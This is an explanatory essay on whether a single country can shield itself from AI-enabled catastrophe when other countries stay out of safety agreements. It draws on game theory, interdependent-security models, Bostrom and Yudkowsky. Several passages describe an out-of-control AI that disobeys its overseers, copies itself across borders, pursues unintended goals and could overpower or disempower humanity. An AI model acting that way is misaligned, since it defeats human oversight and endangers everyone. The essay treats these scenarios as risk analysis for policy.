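# Can One Country Be Protected from AI-Enabled Catastrophe if Others Are Careless or Refuse to Cooperate?

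## The question and the distinctions it needs

The term "AI-enabled catastrophe" covers disasters that artificial intelligence could cause, or make easier to cause, on a scale that threatens whole countries or humanity. A government can guard against them by regulating the companies that develop AI within its borders, securing the computer networks that hospitals and power stations depend on, and preparing for engineered diseases. But its laws don't apply in other countries, where the danger may begin.

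Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of Canada's Parliament, raised this difficulty on 1 December 2025 at a House of Commons ethics committee hearing on AI regulation. He described a case in which Canada restricts development at home and signs treaties with many countries, but Russia or China stays out. He asked whether Canadians would then "just watch and hope that things don't get out of hand" while their adversaries ran an arms race. The official transcript, the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), records a further question immediately afterward, which was whether a country could use its own AI models to defend itself against those of rogue states.

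*Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, on openparliament.ca, attributes the reply to Gabriel Alfour, chief technology officer of the AI safety firm Conjecture. He focused on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Alfour argued that once anyone builds it, no country controls it, so a Russian superintelligence would be as bad for Russia as for Canada. Until then, he argued, developers can still steer their systems and gain a good deal from stronger ones, which makes the race real and international agreements necessary. Alfour also helped found ControlAI, a non-profit that warns legislators about extinction risk, so he came with a position to advance. He gave no direct answer on defensive models. In the second hour, Barrett put a similar question to Carole Piovesan, a lawyer, who told him, according to openparliament.ca,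 that Canada "won't be able to do it alone at all". Her reasons concerned how countries set and enforce common norms. Nobody at the hearing settled the separate question of whether a defence would hold after those norms had failed.

*International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, asks whether countries can simply regulate AI within their own borders and answers "no, not effectively". It gives three reasons: no country has a monopoly on AI development, a disaster would have worldwide effects, and governments that fear falling behind will be slow to impose strict rules on their own. These reasons count against relying on domestic regulation of developers, but they bear much less on how far a country could protect itself by other means.

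Governments have since taken small steps toward cooperation. In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). That same week his AI minister announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, a non-profit trying to develop a safer kind of AI. Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expects to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But the dialogue is not a treaty, so Barrett's premise still stands.

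### Three dangers

An **engineered pandemic** is an outbreak of a disease that someone has deliberately made or altered. AI can help people design or produce a pathogen they could not have made without it, and infected travellers then carry the disease across borders. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded LawZero, explains in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that attackers have an advantage because they can develop such a weapon in secret and release it all at once, before defenders have started looking for a cure. He adds that armies seldom use bioweapons because a pathogen may mutate and infect the side that released it.

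A **cyberattack on essential services** shuts down or damages the systems behind electricity, water, hospitals or payments. AI helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software faster and with fewer skilled people. They can carry out the attack over the internet from another country.

An **out-of-control AI** is a system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and no longer obeys them. The AI itself is the danger. It could cross a border by copying itself to computers abroad or by acting on foreign networks from where it already runs. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, told the Canadian committee that a superintelligent system would probably be a computer file that spreads and that nobody could delete. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which require bulky uranium and centrifuges that are hard to hide. Data centres are also somewhat hard to hide,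 but open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone with suitable hardware to run, are not. Leahy's forecast leaves out a practical limit, which is that a copied file does harm only where machines can run it.

The dangers can also combine. Bengio thinks a hostile AI might well choose a bioweapon, because it would not fear infection as a human attacker would. A country's vaccine programme designed for terrorist attacks could therefore also help against an out-of-control AI, but only if the AI used a bioweapon.

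### Willing countries and able countries

Coverage is the share of countries, or of dangerous capability, to which a protective measure applies. The two shares can differ greatly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development. A treaty between those two alone would cover about one per cent of the world's countries but most of the leading AI work. A non-party is a country that has not joined an agreement.

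A country that joins a safety agreement may still fail to do what it agreed to. Compliance is a country's willingness to follow a safety rule and enforce it on people and companies within its borders. Competence is its ability to carry out the rule.

Suppose a small country, Tavaria, signs an agreement against training AI systems above a set amount of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI). Its government intends to comply and passes the law within weeks, but the new inspectorate has only four employees, and none of them can tell from a data centre's records what its chips are doing. A foreign company rents a warehouse outside the capital and trains a forbidden system there for five months. Tavaria has complied fully, but it has almost no competence to enforce the agreement, so its neighbours are no safer than if it had cheated. If Tavaria instead had a hundred excellent inspectors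 and a president who ordered them to stay away from the army's laboratory, it would be competent but not compliant. The two failures need different remedies, because threats or inducements might change the president's mind, but sanctions would not have taught the four inspectors to read the records.

Large countries can have the same trouble. Besides their dialogue, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article whose title means "How the two superpowers will tame artificial intelligence", points out that both governments may lack the information to put into it, even if they sincerely want to send a warning. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal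 centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. China's government has far more power over its companies, but it spreads that power across several agencies, some of which are short of technical skill. Many of the best Chinese experts work in private research institutes that have no authority to demand access to a company's models.

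### Stopping a danger at its source or at its target

Prevention at the source means stopping a dangerous act or system where it would begin, such as in the laboratory that would make a pathogen or the data centre that would train an AI. Local defence means measures a country takes at home, such as vaccines, border screening, secure software and backup power, to reduce the harm from a danger that has begun elsewhere.

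*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction. It describes a chain of five steps in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it harmfully, the use does initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Measures at the first two steps change which AI exists and who has it. Measures at the remaining steps adapt society to the AI that exists, by making harmful use harder or costlier, by making it fail, or by limiting the damage when it succeeds. For a terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure, the paper's examples include better detection of intrusions, AI-assisted cyber defence, spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. The paper compares using both kinds of measures to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also adapt to the warming that happens anyway.

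Local defence covers measures that a government can carry out with its own people on its own territory. Some adaptation measures do not qualify, because they depend on other countries even though they come late in the chain. For example, Bernardi and colleagues list international justice agreements among the ways to discourage cyberterrorism, but those work only if a foreign government arrests the suspect or hands them over. Where a non-party will not restrain its developers, other governments have little besides local defence and coercion.

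### What "protected" means

Protection can be full, which removes a country's risk, or partial, which lowers it. The value of partial protection depends on how the disaster would end, and there are three outcomes to consider separately.

**The country suffers less.** The disaster reaches the country and does damage, but preparation means that fewer people die or services return sooner. Most cyberattacks and most pandemics belong in this category. Protection here is a matter of degree, so every improvement at home helps. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a one per cent chance that a disaster begins abroad and kills a million people in the country, an expected toll of 10,000 a year. An international agreement that halves the chance of the disaster beginning would reduce the expected toll to 5,000. Local defences that prevent nine deaths in ten would reduce it to 1,000,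 and they don't require any other country's agreement.

**The country survives while others do not.** In this sense, "protected" means that the population lives and the state keeps working after much of the world has collapsed. Local defences could determine whether that happens, but a country cannot choose to build all of them. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand global catastrophes, including pandemics and large cyberattacks. It lists geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems among the features that help most, but finds no place resilient to every kind of catastrophe. Australia does well against the widest range, but would still need international trade and cooperation. Some of the helpful features also conflict, so a country that prepares well for one disaster may become more vulnerable to another.

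**Nobody survives.** Suppose the same one per cent annual chance applies to a disaster that kills everyone everywhere. Vaccines, bunkers and backup generators that would have saved nine people in ten save none, or keep some of them alive a few months longer. Local defence lowers the chance of losing everyone only if it makes the disaster less likely to begin or helps stop it before it runs its course. It might do so if a country's own systems could find an out-of-control AI and cut it off from the machines it runs on, including those abroad, or delay it long enough for someone to do so.

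Part of this is true by definition, because if a defence kept one country alive, the outcome would be "the country survives while others do not" rather than "nobody survives". The open question is which dangers could reach everybody. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three phases, each with its own layer of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive a global one. A danger has to get through every layer to kill everyone, and it is not obvious that a pandemic could. The review *Extinction of the human species* judges that pandemics and nuclear war amply justify prevention, but finds it unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction.

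Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from AI-aided cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity would plausibly lead to extinction. Bengio similarly warns that a rogue superintelligence "would not respect any border", and that if people lose control of one, "we all lose". These warnings concern systems nobody has built yet, and people who expect well-defended countries to hold out against such systems disagree. The disagreement matters for Barrett's question because it is about whether a country's own defences could save it or whether its safety depends on what happens in someone else's data centre.

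### Three answers

People who have thought about how many other countries must act give three broad answers.

1. An agreement must cover every country, because a single careless or hostile one is enough for the danger to begin (economists speak of a weakest-link good).
2. A coalition of key countries is enough, provided that its members hold most of the dangerous capability, or the means to make it, and can bring the remaining countries in or hold them back.
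3. A country can largely protect itself, through strong defences at home and advanced AI of its own, even if others are careless or refuse to cooperate.

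## How one country's risk depends on the others

Whether one careless country can undo the others' work depends on how all the countries' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) compares three rules for combining them. In the table, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the countries' efforts and G is the safety they all share. The table applies each rule to three countries that contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort.

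| Rule | Formula | Shared safety | Shared safety if the 2 rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 16 | 18 |
| Minimum (weakest link) | G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum (best shot) | G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 9 | 9 |

Hirshleifer illustrates the minimum rule with Anarchia, a low-lying island threatened by the sea. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. Once the water passes the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so no one gains by building higher than that.

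Hirshleifer found that people fall less far short of the ideal contribution under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and furthest short under the maximum rule. An islander who skimps on his dyke floods his own house, so he can't rely on his neighbours' efforts instead. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a two-person version from a later textbook. Contributing costs 1, and each person receives 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. Each therefore wants to contribute if the other will and keep his money if the other won't, so the difficulty is mostly whether they trust each other to contribute.

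Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* works out who sets the level of safety when people want dykes of different heights. Under the minimum rule, it is whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, because nobody else gains by doing more than that person will. Under the other two rules, it is whoever has the highest ratio, and the rest contribute nothing. If members' costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a very high ratio, which helps under the sum rule, and somebody with a very low ratio, which hurts under the minimum rule. If all the members are identical, adding more of them does no harm even under the minimum rule, but countries are far from identical, so the number that an agreement has to cover matters.

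Brooks disputes the island example itself. Suppose two people divide a square island into equal halves, so that each has a coastline as long as two sides of the square. In the orthodox account, they can build walls only along the coast, but an owner who distrusts his neighbour can also build one down the middle of the island. He then has to build three sides' worth of wall instead of two, but he stays dry whatever the neighbour does. Brooks makes a similar point about wartime convoys, which textbooks describe as no safer than their slowest ship. The *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic without an escort because it was fast enough to evade submarines.

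The inland wall is a local defence in the sense used here, and it shows that the minimum rule applies only where no such wall is possible. Cooperation can still be worthwhile where a wall is possible. If one owner walls in his whole plot and the other then completes his own coast, together they build the equivalent of five sides of the island, whereas a joint dyke around it needs four. Brooks is right about the dykes, but his argument requires a wall that one owner can afford and that the water can't get around. Whether a country has a comparable defence against a pathogen or a hostile AI is a factual question, and the answer may differ between dangers.

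### Smallpox and the asteroid

The economist Scott Barrett applied the three rules to countries. In a commentary for Resources, he imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly cause human extinction. One successful effort to deflect it would save everyone, and a single country would have enough reason to pay for it alone. Climate change follows the sum rule because it depends on total emissions. Smallpox eradication followed the minimum rule because it required the active cooperation of every country.

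His confidence about the asteroid is in tension with Hirshleifer's finding that the maximum rule makes underprovision worse. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Scott Barrett's book of the same name, notes that leaders would rather leave the cost of such projects to other countries that can afford them. The asteroid is a favourable case because the collision is certain and the loss total, so the benefit to one country of preventing it exceeds almost any cost. If the danger were less certain, several capable countries might each wait for another to pay.

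Smallpox eradication shows what it took to cover every country. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, reports that an early campaign with little international money stopped transmission in some 30 countries, but the disease persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa. The World Health Organization began an intensified programme in 1967. The Center for Global Development reports that foreign donors gave $98 million and the countries that still had the disease spent $200 million. It calculates that the United States saves as much as it contributed in total every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

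Money for smallpox eradication was hard to raise, even though Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the worldwide benefits at more than 400 times the costs. He concludes that success was not inevitable. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, so the campaign depended on others to provide it. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. That government fell in 1991, and in his commentary Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox under such conditions.

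The weak links in the smallpox eradication campaign mostly lacked competence, which other countries could supply. Dangerous AI is a harder problem. No government stood to gain from having smallpox, but many expect to gain from more capable AI. Countries could also stop vaccinating once smallpox was eradicated, whereas a ban on dangerous AI systems would have to hold for as long as anyone could build them.

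### An experiment with an unknown threshold

Nobody can yet say how strict AI safety rules must be to prevent a catastrophe. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) tested how well groups cooperate when they don't know how much effort is enough. The experiment put 580 university students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token a student contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. Contributing cost the student €0.10 per token for the first ten and €0.50 per token after that. If the group missed a threshold, all ten members lost €15.

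In half of the treatments, every member had to reach the threshold individually (the minimum rule). In the other half, only the group's total mattered. Some groups knew the exact threshold, and others knew only the range from which a computer would draw it. Players exchanged non-binding pledges before deciding. The table gives each treatment's average probability of success.

| What players knew about the threshold (per person) | Every member must reach it | The group's total must reach it |
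|---|---|---|
| Exactly 15 tokens | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

With a known threshold, the minimum rule did as well as Hirshleifer's reasoning would suggest. When the threshold was uncertain, its performance collapsed, although average contributions hardly changed. The cause was a small minority of players who gave nothing. With the widest range of possible thresholds, they were 5 per cent of players under the minimum rule, and the others could not make up for them. If one person in twenty gives nothing, about 40 per cent of ten-person groups will include such a person by chance, and four of the ten groups in that treatment were certain to fail. Under the sum rule, the differences between treatments were not statistically significant.

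Pledges helped a great deal. In a first round without them, only 30 per cent of groups succeeded under either rule with a known threshold, and under the minimum rule with the widest range the average chance of success was 2 per cent. The players in Vienna mostly kept their pledges, which may not be typical. Carlsson and colleagues report that in similar experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, players gave only about half of what they had pledged. Success under the sum rule fell from 80 per cent with a known threshold to 7 per cent with an uncertain one.

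The stakes were small, the players had identical means and interests, and no treatment had more than ten groups, so the percentages don't carry over to governments. The mechanism might, because an agreement that needs every member fails if even one expects little of the others and so does little itself. A clear common standard could help. Varian observes that a legal standard of care gives people a level to coordinate on, and a treaty limit on training compute could do the same for governments, though if the limit were set too high, they would all settle on too little safety.

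### Whether precaution pays when others take none

Precautions cost money, and a government may reasonably ask what they achieve if its neighbours take none. Economists call this interdependent security, in which one actor's risk depends on others' precautions as well as its own. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled it with two airlines that must each decide whether to screen luggage for bombs.

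An airline that doesn't screen bags has a chance p of losing a plane to a bomb in its own passengers' luggage. Screening costs c and removes that chance. Without screening, the airline also has a chance q of passing a bomb on to the other airline, which doesn't check transferred bags. An airline hit by a bomb loses L, and a second bomb adds nothing to the loss. The table gives one airline's expected cost in each situation, with figures calculated from Kunreuther and Heal's values (p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 95).

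| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | c = 95 | c + qL = 295 |
| This airline does not | pL = 100 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening pays when c < pL, which means when it costs less than 100. If the other airline does not, screening pays when c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL. Subtracting qL from both sides leaves

c < pL(1 − q),

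so screening must now cost less than 80. The benefit is smaller because there is a chance q that a transferred bomb will destroy the plane anyway, and then the money spent on screening has saved nothing.

If screening costs 95, each airline will screen if it expects the other to, and won't if it expects the other not to. Both outcomes are stable, but each airline loses 95 if both screen and 280 if neither does. The same two outcomes are stable at any screening cost between 80 and 100, and credible assurances may be enough to get both airlines to screen. Between 100 and 280, both airlines would still gain if both screened, but each would save money by not screening, whatever the other did. Assurances won't solve that, so somebody has to enforce the agreement. An AI safety agreement could face either problem, depending on how much its rules cost the countries that follow them.

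With more than two actors, the result depends on whether the danger is used up when it strikes. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, contrast a bomb, which destroys one plane, with a computer virus, which can damage every machine on a network. Kunreuther and Heal's formula for bombs shows that as the number of unscreened airlines grows, the expected harm they do to any one airline approaches (1 − e^(−q))L. That is at most 63 per cent of L, so an airline keeps at least 37 per cent of its original incentive to screen. (The 2003 paper gives 63 per cent as the part of the incentive that remains, apparently by a slip.)

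For a virus, the condition for precaution to pay when nobody else takes any becomes

c < pL(1 − q)^(n−1),

where n is the number of computers. With the same p, q and L, an owner would pay up to 80 for protection on a network of two computers, 41 on a network of five, 13 on a network of ten and about 1.4 on a network of twenty. On a large enough network of careless owners, it makes no sense to be the only careful one. A pathogen or a self-copying AI would resemble the virus, because harming one country does not stop it from harming the next.

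All of this assumes prevention at the source, a precaution that works only against dangers that start at home, such as screening one's own passengers. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), a later paper with the same main title, also considers complete protection, which works wherever the danger began. Its examples are a perfect vaccine and the Israeli airline El Al, which checks transferred bags as well as its own. The incentives then reverse. With the numbers above, complete protection is worth up to 100 if the neighbour is careful and up to 280 if the neighbour is careless. So carelessness abroad weakens a government's reason to pay for prevention at the source and strengthens its reason to pay for local defence. A government with careless neighbours might sensibly buy vaccines while neglecting its own laboratories, which would leave the neighbours in more danger than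 before.

### The smallest group that brings in the rest

When everyone is careless because everyone else is, a few actors may be able to change the outcome for all. Heal and Kunreuther define a critical coalition as a group whose precautions make it worthwhile for everyone else to take precautions too. The smallest such group is the minimum critical coalition. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this smallest group consists of the actors whose carelessness harms others most and is also the cheapest to persuade.

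Their example has three airlines, and a bomb again causes a loss of 1,000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10 per cent chance of loading a bomb that explodes on their own plane, and the same chance of passing one to each of the others. Airline 3 has a 20 per cent chance of destroying its own plane and a 30 per cent chance of passing a bomb to each of the others. Screening costs the first two airlines 85 each and the third 200.

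1. If nobody else screens, it is worth at most 63 to airline 1 or 2, and at most 162 to airline 3. All three decline, and their expected losses are 433, 433 and 352.
2. A regulator compels airline 3 to screen. The most that airline 1 or 2 would pay rises to 90, because the largest outside threat has gone.
3. Screening costs them 85, so both now choose it. The three airlines' costs fall to 85, 85 and 200.

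The two small airlines gain so much that they could profitably pay the large one to screen. The airlines may also start screening one after another. If airline 2's screening cost were 95 instead of 85, airline 1 would start first. That would raise the most airline 2 was willing to pay for screening to 100, so airline 2 would follow. Heal and Kunreuther call this cascading.

A coalition like this needs some way to get its first members to act, and countries have no regulator above them. *Interdependent Security* (Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag, 2002) suggests that an airline association could tell its members to refuse transferred bags from airlines that don't screen them. Governments could try something similar by restricting trade or technology sharing with careless countries.

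Two features of the model limit how far its results apply to AI. Tipping works by changing an actor's incentives, so it can improve compliance but not competence. Airline 3's conversion would not help a small airline that did not know how to operate a scanner. Tipping also requires that precautions give only partial protection. Where complete protection is available, each actor who buys it makes it less valuable to the rest, so no group can tip the others.

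An attack may not begin with the group that does the most harm on average, either. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. Terrorists had checked in the bag containing it on Malta, with an airline whose security was minimal. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and London, but nobody inspected it at either airport because staff assumed that this had been done on Malta. Heal and Kunreuther expect attackers to move toward weaker targets as others improve, which in their model gives the remaining airlines more reason to invest in security and makes tipping easier. But a state too poor or disorganised to respond would become the attackers' best starting point.

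### A worked example

A simple formula shows how coverage and local defence combine. Suppose that n countries are outside any effective control, and that each has an independent chance p of starting a catastrophe in a given year. Local defence stops a share d of the catastrophes that begin. The chance that a particular country starts one that gets through is p(1 − d), and the chance that none of the n does so is (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. The yearly risk is therefore

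1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

The numbers below are illustrative. They take p as 1 per cent, and the last column assumes that nothing changes for ten years.

| Countries outside control (n) | Share stopped by local defence (d) | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 18.2% | 86.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 20 | 90% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Bringing fifteen of the twenty countries under control removes about three-quarters of the yearly risk. Good local defence removes about nine-tenths, and an agreement alone would have to cover eighteen of the twenty to do the same. The effects of the two measures multiply, so each still reduces the risk when the other is in place.

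Covering only some countries helps here because p, the yearly chance that any one uncontrolled country starts a catastrophe, is small. If p were 50 per cent, cutting the number of uncontrolled countries from twenty to five would lower the total yearly risk only from almost 100 per cent to 97 per cent, and a single remaining country would still leave it at 50 per cent. People who call AI safety a weakest-link good are in effect assuming that p is high, or that the danger will last long enough for a small yearly chance to add up to a large one.

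Some countries are also more likely than others to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two of the twenty each have a 5 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, and the other eighteen each have a 0.5 per cent chance. Without defences, the combined yearly risk is 17.5 per cent, and controlling only those two reduces it to 8.6 per cent. A treaty that covers a tenth of the countries can remove about half of the risk, provided that the dangerous work does not move elsewhere. But if the agreement that leaves out five countries also drives risky laboratories into them, raising each one's yearly chance from 1 per cent to 4 per cent, the combined risk returns to 18.5 per cent.

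The formula does not hold when countries' failures are correlated. Developers in many countries might rely on the same flawed safety technique or build on the same open-weight model. In the extreme case, all twenty countries fail in the same year or none does. The yearly risk without defences is then 1 per cent instead of 18.2 per cent, but controlling fifteen of the countries does not lower it, because the remaining five fail whenever the others would have. Several catastrophes would also happen at once, and a health service or repair crew that could deal with one might not be able to deal with five. An estimate of d based on single disasters would then be too high.

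If d is zero for everyone, all countries face the same risk. If one of twenty equally dangerous countries makes its own laboratories safe, its yearly risk falls only from 18.2 per cent to 17.4 per cent, and any further reduction has to come from the other nineteen.

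## The view that every country must be covered

If one uncontrolled country could ruin all the others, an agreement would have to cover every country. Two well-known arguments reach this conclusion, starting from different dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), worries mainly about inventions that would let small groups kill on an enormous scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worry about superintelligence.

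### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved well out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

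1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
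3. People and governments have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. It is still far short of extinction, so his hypothesis includes disasters that a well-prepared country might survive.

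Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", is an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard's colleagues would have had little reason to stop publishing unless he explained the danger, which would have spread the dangerous knowledge. Had the United States closed its physics departments, scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. Bostrom thinks that hundreds of people, moved by hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, would each have destroyed a city.

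The number of attackers needed to bring down civilisation depends on how much harm each can do. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five working for a year. If the team makes one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. But if it makes a pathogen that kills billions of people from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one such team has to succeed.

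"Easy nukes" is one of four kinds of vulnerability he describes. The last column of the table shows what each would mean for coverage.

| Bostrom's illustration | What goes wrong | Whom the world would have to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Anyone able to do it, in any country |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking before their rivals do | The few states that have the weapons |
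| Worse global warming | Very many people each do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Most of those people, though a few can slip through |
| Surprising strangelets | An experiment that responsible scientists think safe destroys the planet | Whoever might run the experiment |

These differences explain why Bostrom pairs policing within states with governance among them. Preventing a first strike requires governance among states, because even perfect police cannot stop their own government from launching one. Easy nukes require policing, because a treaty cannot stop a lone attacker whom nobody is watching. A pathogen that any small group could make requires both, because every government would have to watch its own population and some would prefer not to.

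With a pathogen of that kind, Bostrom writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to set up the necessary surveillance and control. He allows that a government might refuse for respectable reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy, but he still compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists because it lacks competence. He also notes that countries do not coordinate their background checks on laboratory staff, so a malicious scientist can look for a country with laxer rules.

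The surveillance he describes goes far beyond anything that exists. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. AI software would classify what the wearer was doing, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately, and he does not say that anyone should build the system. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says his argument is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that other reasons may outweigh it.

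One of Bostrom's estimates suggests that covering most countries might achieve little. He thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from an easy-nukes technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so he treats it as about equally likely to let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. If one attacker could kill everyone, cutting the number of attackers from 1,000 to 500 would hardly help.

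The same reasoning applies to a treaty that leaves countries out. Suppose perfect policing stopped nine-tenths of the world's would-be attackers and the rest lived in countries outside the treaty. A tenfold cut equals about 3.3 halvings, so on Bostrom's figures it would remove between 17 and 33 per cent of the risk. In the earlier example of twenty equally dangerous countries, controlling fifteen removed about three-quarters of the risk. The reduction is much smaller on Bostrom's figures because he gives real weight to technologies with which almost any remaining group of attackers would be large enough to cause a catastrophe.

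### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), sets out their reasoning roughly as follows.

1. Engineers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do.
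2. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program plays as if it wants to win.
3. Those goals will differ from the ones the developers intended. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream.
4. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people. It could think much faster than they do, copy itself and invent weapons that nobody had foreseen, so it would win any conflict.

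This argument applies even if nobody wants a catastrophe. If it is correct, a well-meaning company in a well-run democracy would be as dangerous as a terrorist group, and having trustworthy neighbours would not make a country safe.

Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that if data centres were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce the superintelligence that kills everyone else. When the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a machine in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. Yudkowsky proposes gathering all the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allowing their use only under international supervision.

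He also rejects the idea that a partial shutdown brings partial safety. In his view, stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 per cent of the people. He is right about the death toll if nothing useful happens during the delay. But *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, suggests that eighty extra years before superintelligence might well be enough. If time is that valuable, an agreement among some countries that delayed superintelligence by ten years would be worth having too.

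In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect governments that understand the danger to join, because no government wants to kill its own people and itself. A reckless one might try to build superintelligence anyway if it believed that doing so had a 95 per cent chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but if a leader believes them, they say the major powers should make it clear that they would treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, and should use military force if the warning failed. Yudkowsky's hardest case is North Korea, which he says has about fifty nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have other countries threaten to destroy it with conventional weapons, then do so if necessary. He doubts that North Korea would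 respond with a nuclear attack, but would accept that risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent, including the American strike on Iran in June 2025, but it is a weak one for their purpose. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived because those states have not used them since 1945. If building a superintelligence is itself the fatal act, a ban that let nine states build one would have failed completely. Iran also belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the strike is little evidence about attacking a country that has not joined a treaty. A defender of their plan could answer that the great powers would enforce a ban far more strictly if they expected to die from a single breach. That may be so, but then the plan depends on their becoming convinced of the danger, and the nuclear precedent does not help show that they would.

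### Three premises

Both arguments have the same structure:

1. **Somebody would do it.** If people in an uncontrolled country are able to cause the catastrophe, some of them eventually will, whether from malice, ambition or error.
2. **Nobody can withhold the means.** Other countries cannot keep the necessary knowledge, materials or machines out of their hands.
3. **No defence works afterwards.** Once the pathogen or the AI is loose, no country can protect itself.

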